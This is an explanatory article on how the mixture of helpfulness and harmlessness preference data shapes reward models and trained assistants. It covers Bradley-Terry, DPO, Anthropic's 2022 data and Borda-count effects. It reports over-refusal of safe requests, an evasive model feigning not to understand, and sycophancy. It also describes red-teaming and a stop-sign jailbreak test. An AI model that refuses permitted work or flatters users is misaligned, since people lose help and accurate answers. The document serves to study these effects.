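# How the proportions of preference data subsets shape a trained model's behavior

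## Preference pairs and the instructions annotators receive

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a large body of writing. Developers then tune it to act as an assistant, and much of this tuning relies on preference data. Each example in this data is a pair of responses to the same prompt, with a label showing which one a person or another model judged better. The model learns what kind of answer to give from many such examples.

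A preference dataset usually has several parts, called preference subsets. Annotators for one subset may have been told to choose the more helpful answer, and annotators for another to provoke the model into saying something harmful. A subset's share of the training data is its mixture proportion. These proportions can change how often the trained model refuses requests, how readily it agrees with its user, and how well it does at tasks such as programming.

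### From a pair to a trained model

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$, and a rejected response $y_r$. The prompt can be one question or a whole conversation up to the user's latest message. The label records only that one response was judged better than the other, and both may be bad. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) found that in one widely used public dataset, the response that annotators preferred as less harmful is often still harmful.

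To get from comparisons to scores, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, $r(x,y)$, and that a judge prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The sign $\succ$ means "beats", $\exp$ is the exponential function, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+\exp(-z))$, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. The probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them, as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

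Nobody can observe the hidden scores, so developers train a reward model to estimate them. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Its training minimizes the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

$\phi$ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters, $r_\phi$ for the score it outputs, $D$ for the dataset of pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over that dataset, and $\log$ for the natural logarithm. If the reward model scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, the loss on that pair is about 0.13. If it scores the rejected response two points higher, the loss is about 2.13, and training adjusts the parameters much more strongly to correct the order. Every pair counts once in the average, whatever instructions its annotator received,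 so a subset with three quarters of the pairs supplies three quarters of the terms.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model then serves as an automatic judge. The language model writes responses to a supply of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

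The symbol $\theta$ denotes the language model's parameters, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it answers prompt $x$ with response $y$, and $D_x$ is the collection of prompts. The reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage, usually after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example responses. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the current model has moved from the reference model. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ over responses that the current model writes, and it is zero when the two models agree. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Developers include the penalty because a reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data, and training a language model to score highly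 can lead it to produce text unlike that data.

The penalty's importance varies in practice. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic set its coefficient to only 0.001 and suspected they could have done without it. They used 137,000 prompts from the preference data and 369,000 new ones generated by a language model. The mix of prompts in RLHF can therefore differ from the mix of pairs used to train the reward model.

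Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution for any reward $r$:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

The best possible model, $\pi^*$, is the reference model with its probabilities tilted toward high-reward responses. $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean going through every possible response, which is hopeless, but solving the equation for the reward gives

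$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. With the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, what remains is an implicit score that contains only probabilities a developer can compute:

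$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

DPO puts this score into the reward model loss, in the place of $r_\phi$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_c) - s_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

Training widens the gap between the chosen and the rejected response, but the chosen response may still become less likely. Lambert notes that both probabilities often fall, with the rejected response's falling further. Each pair counts once in the average, but a pair produces a larger update when the implicit scores currently rank the rejected response above the chosen one.

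### Two tasks, two kinds of label

All of these formulas take the label as given, but the label depends on what the annotators had to do. Anthropic's 2022 data collection is a good case to study because it used almost the same interface for two tasks with opposite instructions.

Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with a model and pick one of two responses at each turn. The conversation continued from the chosen response, and a typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Workers could also indicate how strongly they preferred their choice. The researchers left out comparisons with the weakest preference and counted the rest equally.

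On the helpfulness task, workers asked for help with any text-based task, such as a question, a document or a plan, and chose the more helpful and honest response. The guidance warned them about invented facts, statistics and web addresses, but they still often preferred responses with links that led nowhere. The longer version of the instructions also told them that the assistant should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests, and a later message to regular workers suggested that they try sensitive or bad-seeming tasks, such as rewriting an angry email full of curse words to be friendly. The helpfulness subset therefore probably contains some pairs in which a refusal won, and some borderline prompts, meaning safe requests that resemble harmful ones.

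The other task was red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes it in detail. Workers had to get the assistant "to say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". They received a short list of example topics but no definition of harm, and at each turn they chose the *more* harmful of two responses. For training, Anthropic reversed the label and trained the reward model to predict which response the red-teamers had found less harmful. In the notation above, the response that a worker chose became $y_c$ in the helpfulness task but $y_r$ in red-teaming.

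Ganguli and colleagues showed red-teamers two responses per turn because this gave them two chances to catch the model misbehaving, and each choice also produced a training pair. They moved away from the more natural instruction, to pick the *least* harmful response, because some workers in early versions of the experiment found it confusing to provoke harm and then choose against it, and made errors.

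Reversing the instruction caused a problem that flipping the labels could not fix. Because each conversation continued from the worker's pick, red-team conversations tended to get worse as they went on. By the third turn the assistant may already have said something bad, and both new responses build on it. Bai and colleagues concluded that models could learn what not to do from their harmlessness data, but little about how to answer a harmful request skillfully. They had in mind an assistant that explains the problem and tries to talk the user out of it, which they nicknamed a "hostage negotiator". A curt "I can't answer that" is probably enough to score well on red-team prompts, and it is much easier to learn. They advised others to have workers choose the better response instead.

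The two subsets also came from partly different workers. About 30 regular workers received high-priority tasks each week, while a larger and less regular group did mainly red-teaming. Ganguli and colleagues counted 324 red-teamers, of whom about 50 produced roughly 80% of the attacks. The labels were noisy, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Raising the share of the harmlessness subset therefore also changes the mix of prompts, conversation histories and people making the judgments, and an experiment that varies only the share cannot separate their effects.

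### How the schedule set the ratio

Bai and colleagues collected their comparisons in three batches as their models improved. The helpfulness shares in the last column are calculated from their rounded counts.

| Tranche | Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons | Helpfulness share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A model tuned to act as if it had read examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | 44,000 | 42,000 | 51% |
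| Rejection sampling | Usually the top-scoring responses out of 16, as ranked by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 | 96% |
| Online | RLHF models, replaced roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | 0 | 100% |
| All three | | 118,000 | 44,000 | 73% |

The base tranche contained almost equal amounts of helpfulness and red-teaming data. Red-teaming then nearly stopped while the helpfulness task continued, raising the overall share of helpfulness data to 73%. Most of the experiments in Anthropic's paper used only the first two tranches, in which that share was about 69%. These proportions resulted from which task was running while each generation of models was available, not from a test of which ratio produces the best assistant.

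The tranches also differ in quality. The later helpfulness pairs compare responses from stronger models, while nearly all the harmlessness pairs compare responses from the first and weakest model. Someone who wants to put greater emphasis on harmlessness using this source can only repeat existing harmlessness pairs, give them more weight, or discard helpfulness pairs.

Two teams can both report training on Anthropic's published preference data and still have used quite different mixtures. Anyone who trains on the whole set adopts, by default, a mix of about three helpfulness pairs to one harmlessness pair. Rafailov and colleagues used the dataset, which they describe as 170,000 dialogues, for the dialogue experiment in the DPO paper, and then had the language model GPT-4 judge how helpful the responses were. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026)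 lists 34,873 helpfulness and 35,908 harmlessness training pairs after long samples were removed, a helpfulness share of about 49%. Those counts would fit a download of the base tranche alone, though the length filter may also have removed more of the helpfulness dialogues, which tend to be longer.

Human annotators no longer produce most of the popular datasets for DPO and similar methods. According to Lambert, a strong language model now typically rates the outputs of other models and picks the best one, so its prompt replaces the annotators' instructions. Some developers skip this judgment. For the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the chosen responses came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model of the same family with 0.6 billion. In these delta learning pairs, the label means only that the stronger model wrote the chosen response. Training applies the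 same loss function to these pairs and to red-team pairs, although the two kinds teach the model very different things.

### Measuring the results

Four properties of the trained model come up again and again in experiments on these mixtures.

The refusal rate is the fraction of test prompts that a model declines to answer. Its meaning depends on the prompts, since a high rate is good on requests for help with a crime but bad on requests for a recipe. Researchers identify refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that", or by asking people or another language model to classify each reply. Evasive replies are harder to identify. When asked how to get rid of homeless people, one of Anthropic's 2022 models replied that it did not understand the question, which a phrase search could easily miss.

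Over-refusal is the refusal of a request that is safe to answer. Researchers measure it as the refusal rate on borderline prompts, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. Chehbouni and colleagues call it "exaggerated safety", a term they trace to a test suite that Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, built around safe questions with alarming words or topics. Excessive caution can also take forms that a refusal rate doesn't measure. At an earlier stage of Anthropic's project, many models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure, which was unhelpful but not a refusal.

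Sycophancy is excessive agreement with the user, or flattery, that often makes a model's answers less accurate. In a common test, researchers ask a model the same question twice, once neutrally and once with a hint of what the user believes, and count how often the answer moves toward the user's view. In another, they object to a correct answer without giving a reason and count how often the model abandons it.

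Capability is how well a model performs tasks with answers that a computer can check. Bai and colleagues measured it with multiple-choice exams such as MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, along with trivia questions and HumanEval, a set of short Python problems graded by whether the program runs correctly. They tested with and without worked examples in the prompt, and the two versions can lead to different conclusions about the same training. Capability differs from helpfulness as annotators rate it, because a model can become more pleasant to talk to without getting better at exam questions.

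Some experiments train only reward models on different mixtures and report accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model gives the chosen response the higher score. Random guessing would get 50%. Comparing many mixtures this way takes little compute, but it shows only whether the reward model can tell good responses from bad ones in data of the same kind. Finding out how a language model behaves when it trains against those scores takes a further experiment, which needs more compute.

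## What a mixture proportion is and when it can matter

A developer who says 30% of the preference data is safety data could mean any of five quantities. Experiments vary different ones, so their results are not always comparable. The table lists all five, with the settings Bai and colleagues used at Anthropic in 2022.

| Quantity | What the developer sets | Anthropic's 2022 project |
|---|---|---|
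| Share of pairs | The fraction of preference pairs from each subset | 0% to 100% harmlessness pairs in steps of 10 points, always 42,000 pairs in total |
| Loss weight | How much the pairs from one subset count in the loss | Weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 on the harmlessness loss |
| Share of prompts in RLHF | The fraction of each kind of prompt that the language model practices on | A larger fraction of helpfulness prompts, after early models became too cautious |
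| Weight on reward signals | How much each of several reward models counts in the total reward | No weights, because one reward model scored everything |
| Number of examples | How many different pairs each subset contains | 118,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons |

With the total fixed at 42,000 pairs, each 10-point rise in the harmlessness share removes 4,200 helpfulness pairs, so a fall in helpfulness accuracy could come from the new ratio or from having less helpfulness data. Adding harmlessness pairs without removing anything avoids that problem but makes the dataset larger.

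The formula for the best possible model, $\pi^*$, gives a separate answer for each prompt that doesn't depend on how often the prompt appears, so in theory the mix of prompts in RLHF should have no effect. Real training runs stop well short of this optimum, so frequency matters. For example, Anthropic's early RLHF models were over-optimized for harmlessness while still under-optimized for helpfulness, and Bai and colleagues partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts.

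A developer with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety can add their scores, with weight $1-\omega$ on one and $\omega$ on the other. If one model's scores run from −10 to 10 and the other's from −1 to 1, the first will largely determine the sum even when the weights are equal. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) combined a reward learned from preferences with a separate task reward in this way and found that results in simulated control tasks were very sensitive to $\omega$.

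The fewer examples a subset has, the more often the model sees each one at a given share of the training run. If a run uses 140,000 pairs and there are only 44,000 different harmlessness pairs, the model sees each of them about once at a harmlessness share of 31% and about twice at 65%. A pilot run a tenth as long could avoid repeating any of them, even at 65%. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) found that this difference makes small pilot runs point to the wrong mixture, and that matching the full run's repetition rate largely fixes the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), giving a small dataset more weight first improved a model's predictions on that kind of text, then made them sharply worse once the data was heavily repeated. Both papers study pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses ordinary text. Their numbers may not carry over to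 preference data, but repetition rates are calculated the same way.

### Turning a loss weight into a share

Suppose a dataset has $n_h$ helpfulness pairs and $n_s$ safety pairs, and the developer multiplies the loss on every safety pair by $\lambda$. If the total loss is a sum over pairs, the effective share of the safety data is

$$p_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\lambda n_s}{n_h + \lambda n_s}$$

Anthropic's first two tranches had 96,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. If each harmlessness comparison has weight $\lambda$ relative to a helpfulness comparison, the effective share of harmlessness data is 31% at $\lambda = 1$, 48% at $\lambda = 2$, 65% at $\lambda = 4$, and 82% at $\lambda = 10$.

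If the developer averages the loss within each subset before applying the weight, the counts cancel and the effective share becomes $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 50% at $\lambda = 1$ and 91% at $\lambda = 10$. Bai and colleagues wrote their total as the helpfulness loss plus $\lambda$ times the harmlessness loss, which could mean that each loss is a sum over examples or an average. They tried weights because they had more helpfulness data, which suggests that they used sums.

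Instead of reweighting the loss, a developer can resample the data, by showing the model safety pairs more often or by dropping helpfulness pairs. Both methods give the same loss on average. But training proceeds in small random batches, and the two methods differ in how much the updates vary from batch to batch. Let $f$ be the safety share in the dataset, $p$ the share the developer wants, and $g_s$ and $g_h$ the gradients (the updates that a safety pair and a helpfulness pair call for). For a model with one parameter, the formulas in An, Ying and Zhu (2020), *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, give the variance of a single update as

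$$\text{resampling:}\quad p\,g_s^2 + (1-p)\,g_h^2 - \bar g^2$$

$$\text{reweighting:}\quad \frac{p^2}{f}\,g_s^2 + \frac{(1-p)^2}{1-f}\,g_h^2 - \bar g^2$$

where $\bar g$ is the average update, the same for both methods. If safety pairs make up 10% of the data and the developer wants them to count for 60%, the factor on $g_s^2$ is 0.6 with resampling and 3.6 with reweighting.

An and colleagues used these same proportions in a toy problem with one parameter and two valleys in the loss, the deeper of which belonged to the rare group. Each example from the rare group had a weight of 6. At a learning rate of 0.5, one such example moved the parameter to the other side of the valley, twice as far from the bottom as before. The reweighted run started close to the deeper valley but ended up in the shallower one after a few steps, while the resampled run stayed near where it started.

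Larger models show a milder version of this. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, trained translation models on a large language pair together with English–Romanian, which had only 600,000 sentence pairs. Showing the Romanian examples more often lowered the error faster than raising their loss weight, though both methods reached about the same error with enough training. Heavy resampling also made the model overfit the Romanian data, so it kept improving on the training examples while getting worse on new ones. To address this, the team resampled heavily at first and then returned to the natural proportions, a simple case of changing the weights during training.

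### When the share drops out

Under ideal conditions, a model trained on 60% safety data is no more cautious on most prompts than one trained on 30%.

Assume unlimited data and a model that can fit any pattern in it. Take a prompt $x$ and two responses to it. Safety annotators prefer the first response with probability $P_s$, and helpfulness annotators prefer it with probability $P_h$. Let $q_s(x)$ and $q_h(x)$ be the density of the prompt in each subset, which is a measure of how common it is there, and let $p$ be the safety share. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a comparison on this prompt came from the safety subset is

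$$w(x) = \frac{p\,q_s(x)}{p\,q_s(x) + (1-p)\,q_h(x)}$$

The logistic loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the frequency in the data, so the model learns the preference

$$P(x) = w(x)\,P_s + \big(1-w(x)\big)\,P_h$$

This assumes that both subsets compare the same two responses equally often. If they don't, $q_s$ and $q_h$ have to measure how often the prompt appears with those two responses.

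The role of $p$ is easier to see in terms of odds:

$$\frac{w(x)}{1-w(x)} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{q_s(x)}{q_h(x)}$$

Raising the safety share from 27%, as in Anthropic's full dataset, to 50% multiplies these odds by about 2.7. This raises $w$ from 27% to 50% for a prompt that is equally common in both subsets, but only from 97% to 99% for one that is 100 times more common in red-team conversations. If a prompt never occurs in the helpfulness subset, $w$ is 1 at any safety share above zero. If the subsets have no prompts in common, the model learns the same preferences at a 10% share as at 90%. It only has to distinguish the two kinds of prompt, and Bai and colleagues suspected that their reward models did roughly this, first classifying the prompt and then scoring the response accordingly.

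Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) tried to study conflict between Anthropic's two subsets in *Distributional Preference Learning*. But reward models trained on both subsets distinguished the two kinds of prompts, and scored responses to harmful prompts by harmlessness and responses to ordinary ones by helpfulness. The researchers got a conflict only after they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. This is good evidence that the two subsets overlap little, though one would expect any overlap to be among borderline prompts.

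If a model has too little capacity, the mixture proportion can affect its behavior even when the subsets' prompts don't overlap. Suppose a reward model gives every refusal one score and every answer another, whatever the prompt. If refusals win 90% of comparisons on harmful prompts and 5% on ordinary ones, and $p$ is the share of comparisons that come from harmful prompts, the model learns the overall rate at which refusals win, $0.9p + 0.05(1-p)$. It then prefers refusals on every prompt once $p$ passes about 53%. Real reward models are far more flexible, but they still use the same parameters for all prompts. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that a limited reward model can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees on the right one, because fitting other comparisons reduces the total loss more.

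The effect of limited capacity can also be abrupt. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) studied pretraining on a mixture of web text and a smaller, fact-rich dataset. When the fact-rich data made up less than a critical share of the mixture, a small model gained nothing from it, because using its limited capacity on the web text reduced the loss more. Larger models should therefore depend less on the mixture, and Anthropic's larger reward models did. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) also cites earlier work in which loss weights affected larger models less.

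Stopping early matters because models learn the more common patterns first. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of two others. The model could tell the common digits apart by step 40, but the rare ones only at about step 183. When the researchers gave the rare digits more weight, the model had made similar progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training with and without the extra weight ends with the same result.

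Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found the same fading in larger networks, where loss weights had an effect early in training but mattered less and less once the networks could classify all the training examples correctly. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, traced the fading to the type of loss. The logistic loss, which both reward models and DPO use, is one of the affected types.

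Loss weights on preference data can still matter. Bai and colleagues typically trained reward models for only one pass over their data, which is probably too little for the weights' effect to fade. And no model can fit two contradictory labels on the same pair of responses, so where annotators truly disagree, the weights should keep their effect however long training lasts.

### A tipping point on a borderline prompt

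For example, a borderline prompt might be equally common in both subsets and have two possible responses, a refusal and a full answer. Safety annotators might prefer the refusal 80% of the time and helpfulness annotators 10% of the time. These numbers are invented, but the rest follows from the formulas.

Since the prompt is equally common in both subsets, $w(x)$ is simply $p$, and the learned probability that the refusal is better is

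$$P = 0.8p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.7p$$

It passes 50% at $p = 4/7$, or about 0.57. This is above one half because the helpfulness annotators agree with one another more than the safety annotators do.

The reward model turns this probability into a gap between two scores, $\log\big(P/(1-P)\big)$. RLHF and DPO then amplify it. For the best possible model $\pi^*$, the odds of refusing are

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{refuse})}{\pi^*(\text{answer})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{refuse})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{answer})}\left(\frac{P}{1-P}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

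With $\beta = 0.1$, the preference odds are raised to the tenth power. If the reference model refuses half the time, the results are as follows.

| Safety share $p$ | Learned preference for refusing | Optimal refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 29% | 0.01% |
| 0.40 | 38% | 0.7% |
| 0.50 | 45% | 12% |
| 0.57 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.60 | 52% | 69% |
| 0.65 | 55.5% | 90% |
| 0.70 | 59% | 97% |

As the share rises from 0.50 to 0.65, the annotators' combined preference moves by about 10 points and the refusal rate moves by almost 80. With $\beta = 1$, the refusal rate would equal the learned preference in the middle column, so there would be no amplification. Given a summed loss and the counts in Anthropic's first two tranches, this increase in share means raising $\lambda$ from about 2.2 to 4.1, which would look like a modest change in a configuration file.

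The optimal refusal rate also depends on how often the reference model refuses. If the reference model refuses only 5% of the time, the optimal rate at $p = 0.65$ is 32% instead of 90%, and it doesn't reach 50% until $p$ is about 0.68.

A real model would probably change more gradually than this table suggests, because training stops before it reaches the optimum and the majority flips at a different proportion for each prompt. It flips only at $p = 0.8$ for a prompt that is three times as common in the helpfulness subset, and at about 0.31 for one that is three times as common in the safety subset. A test suite with hundreds of borderline prompts averages over many such jumps, so its overall refusal rate can rise smoothly even when the model switches suddenly from answering to refusing on individual prompts.

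In the same example, a weight on reward signals is not equivalent to a share of pairs. Suppose a developer trains one reward model on each subset and adds their scores with weights $\omega$ for safety and $1-\omega$ for helpfulness. The safety model's score gap in favor of refusing is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, and the helpfulness model's gap against it is $\log 9 \approx 2.20$. The weighted gaps cancel at $\omega \approx 0.61$, compared with 0.57 for the share of pairs. With equal weights the optimal refusal rate is 1.7%, while an equal share of pairs gives 12%. The results differ because averaging scores gives strong majorities more influence than averaging votes does.

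### More than two responses

The learned ranking follows the majority of the weighted votes when there are two responses, but it may not when there are more. Siththaranjan and colleagues analyzed the case where annotators' choices depend on something the reward model can't see, such as who the annotator was or what mood they were in. They call this hidden context. In a mixed dataset, the hidden context is the instruction the annotator was given. Once a developer pools the subsets, the pairs don't record whether the annotator was judging helpfulness or harmlessness, so the model can only try to infer this from the text.

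They proved that standard preference learning then ranks responses by their Borda count, named after an 18th-century voting rule. A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating another candidate response:

$$\mathrm{BC}(y) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z)$$

Here $m$ is the number of candidates, and $P(y \succ z)$ is the probability that $y$ is preferred to $z$, averaged over all annotators and instructions in proportion to their share of the data.

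The theorem holds because, when the loss is at its minimum, the win rate that the scores predict for each response, averaged over its opponents, must equal its actual average win rate, which is the Borda count. Raising a response's score raises its predicted win rate, so the order of the scores must match the order of the Borda counts. The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons between pairs picked uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any response any score. Halpern and colleagues, who trace the equality of win rates to work by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, relax the assumption about pairs. If some responses appear in comparisons more often than others, the Borda count becomes an average weighted by how often each response appears.

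To see how this changes the earlier example, add a careful answer that helps with the safe part of the request and explains what it leaves out. Suppose the annotators' preferences are these:

| Comparison | Safety annotators | Helpfulness annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal beats full answer | 80% | 10% |
| Refusal beats careful answer | 55% | 5% |
| Careful answer beats full answer | 85% | 40% |

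At $p = 0.5$ the Borda counts are 0.38 for the refusal, 0.46 for the full answer and 0.66 for the careful answer. The careful answer has the highest count at every safety share from about 0.14 to 0.96, although neither group of annotators likes it best. The top-ranked response no longer switches suddenly from answering to refusing, because both groups find the careful answer acceptable. This helps only if the dataset contains careful answers, and Anthropic's red-team data had few of them.

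Borda count can also rank a response first when another response beats it head to head. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, response A beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 90% of the time. A wins both of its contests, but B has the higher Borda count, 0.65 to 0.60, because it beats C by such a wide margin. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the rule's known failures. Without C in the data, A comes first. The poor responses in a dataset can therefore affect how the model ranks the good ones. Halpern and colleagues also point out that language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and that adding more of them to the comparisons can change the scores of all the other responses.

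How large a share does one subset need before its annotators decide the entire ranking? Lin and Brown derived a threshold beyond which this is certain:

$$p > \frac{m-1}{m+N}$$

$N$ is the smallest number of responses that this subset's annotators rank between any two responses on which the groups disagree. If $N$ is zero, the threshold is 0.5 for two responses and 0.9 for ten. This threshold applies to annotators who always choose the response they like better, which is why the noisier annotators in the example above had a tipping point of 0.57. In an experiment with simulated movement tasks, Lin and Brown had the majority supply ten times as much data as the others. The learned reward favored the majority's preferred way of moving but still ranked safe behavior above unsafe, because every simulated user did.

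Comparisons also don't record how strongly people hold their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, while a minority badly need the information. Each comparison counts as one vote, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. Similarly, in safety data, a comparison that rejects a mildly rude response counts as much as one that rejects a dangerous response. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average strength of preference from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. A developer who thinks some harms matter more has to express that another way, for example by giving them a higher weight.

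### Distributional preference learning

A learned preference of 50% can mean that nobody cares which response wins, or that two groups disagree completely. An ordinary reward model gives the two responses equal scores in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model outputs a range of possible scores for each response. In one version the range is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the probability that response $a$ beats response $b$ is

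$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Training on the usual preference pairs sets both numbers. Another version spreads probability over ten fixed score levels. A wide range suggests that people judged the response by different standards, and the developer doesn't need to know which annotator had which instruction.

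The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's chat data after relabeling half of it. The models' estimates of unexplained variation were much higher for the combined data than for either subset alone, as expected if the mixed instructions were the cause. The researchers also tested jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful response. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response above the safe one less often than a helpfulness-only model did, but far more often than a harmlessness-only model did.

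When responses were compared by their average scores, the distributional models did slightly worse than the ordinary model. The improvement came from comparing responses by the low end of their score ranges. For example, one jailbreak asked for an encyclopedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The harmful response had a higher average score than the refusal but also a wider range, so its low end was below the refusal's. Across the jailbreaks, the distributional models using this rule ranked the harmful response higher clearly less often than the ordinary model did, with little or no loss of accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

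The researchers tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot with them. The test also depended on a conflict they had created by relabeling. The original data would contain less hidden disagreement for the method to find, because the prompt usually reveals the instruction.

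## Reward models trained on different shares of helpfulness and harmlessness data

In theory, the mixture proportion hardly matters for a flexible reward model if its training subsets share few prompts and neither is missing. Experiments by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic in 2022 show how far this holds in practice. They trained reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on eleven mixtures of 42,000 pairs each, from 0% to 100% harmlessness pairs in steps of 10 percentage points. They then measured each model's accuracy on held-out helpfulness and harmlessness pairs.

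Models trained on only one subset scored far below 50% on the other. For the larger models, average accuracy over the two test sets rose steeply once the mixture contained some of each subset, then stayed nearly flat. For the smaller models, it rose more gradually to a distinct peak near an even mix. At 52 billion parameters, going from a 30% to a 70% share therefore changed average accuracy much less than going from 0% to 10%.

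### Why accuracy fell below chance

A reward model that had learned a lot about helpfulness but nothing relevant to harm would get about half the harmlessness pairs right by chance. A model that gets only 20% right would get 80% if all its choices were reversed, so it must have learned something that predicts the harmlessness label well, but it counts that in the wrong direction.

Helpfulness and harmlessness data probably push a reward model in opposite directions on whether a response should do what the user asked. When a red-teamer asks for an insult, the response that supplies one is both more helpful and more harmful. A model trained only on helpfulness pairs learns to reward compliance, while one trained only on harmlessness pairs learns to reward evasion. Evasive responses lose most comparisons on ordinary requests.

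The two groups of annotators might still agree about the same responses. The helpfulness subset contains few red-team prompts, so a model trained on it alone has to generalize to them from ordinary requests. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes the same problem in the other direction. A reward model for harmlessness, based on Anthropic's data, gave high scores to refusals of innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. A different reward model, not used in training, penalized the same refusals. The problem did not arise with BeaverTails, a dataset whose prompts really are harmful.

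Mixing subsets doesn't always create a conflict. Bai and colleagues also combined their data with human comparisons of summaries, and large reward models trained on the combination did equally well on both kinds of comparison.

### Why larger models had flatter curves

Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at separating harmful requests from reasonable ones, and so can apply the right standard to each. A separate experiment gives this some support. They measured how far a model's internal activations on a new prompt lay from its activations on helpfulness prompts. Without any harmful prompts as examples, a random red-team prompt lay farther away than a random ordinary one about 85% of the time with the 52-billion-parameter model. Smaller models did worse. With ten harmful prompts added as examples, the figure was 94% for the largest model and 86% for the one with 13 million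 parameters.

So even the smallest model had much of the information it needed to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, and poor recognition of harmful requests probably isn't the whole explanation. A small model may also lack the capacity to learn two different ways of scoring responses. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a similar mechanism for pretraining, in which skills from different domains compete for a model's capacity.

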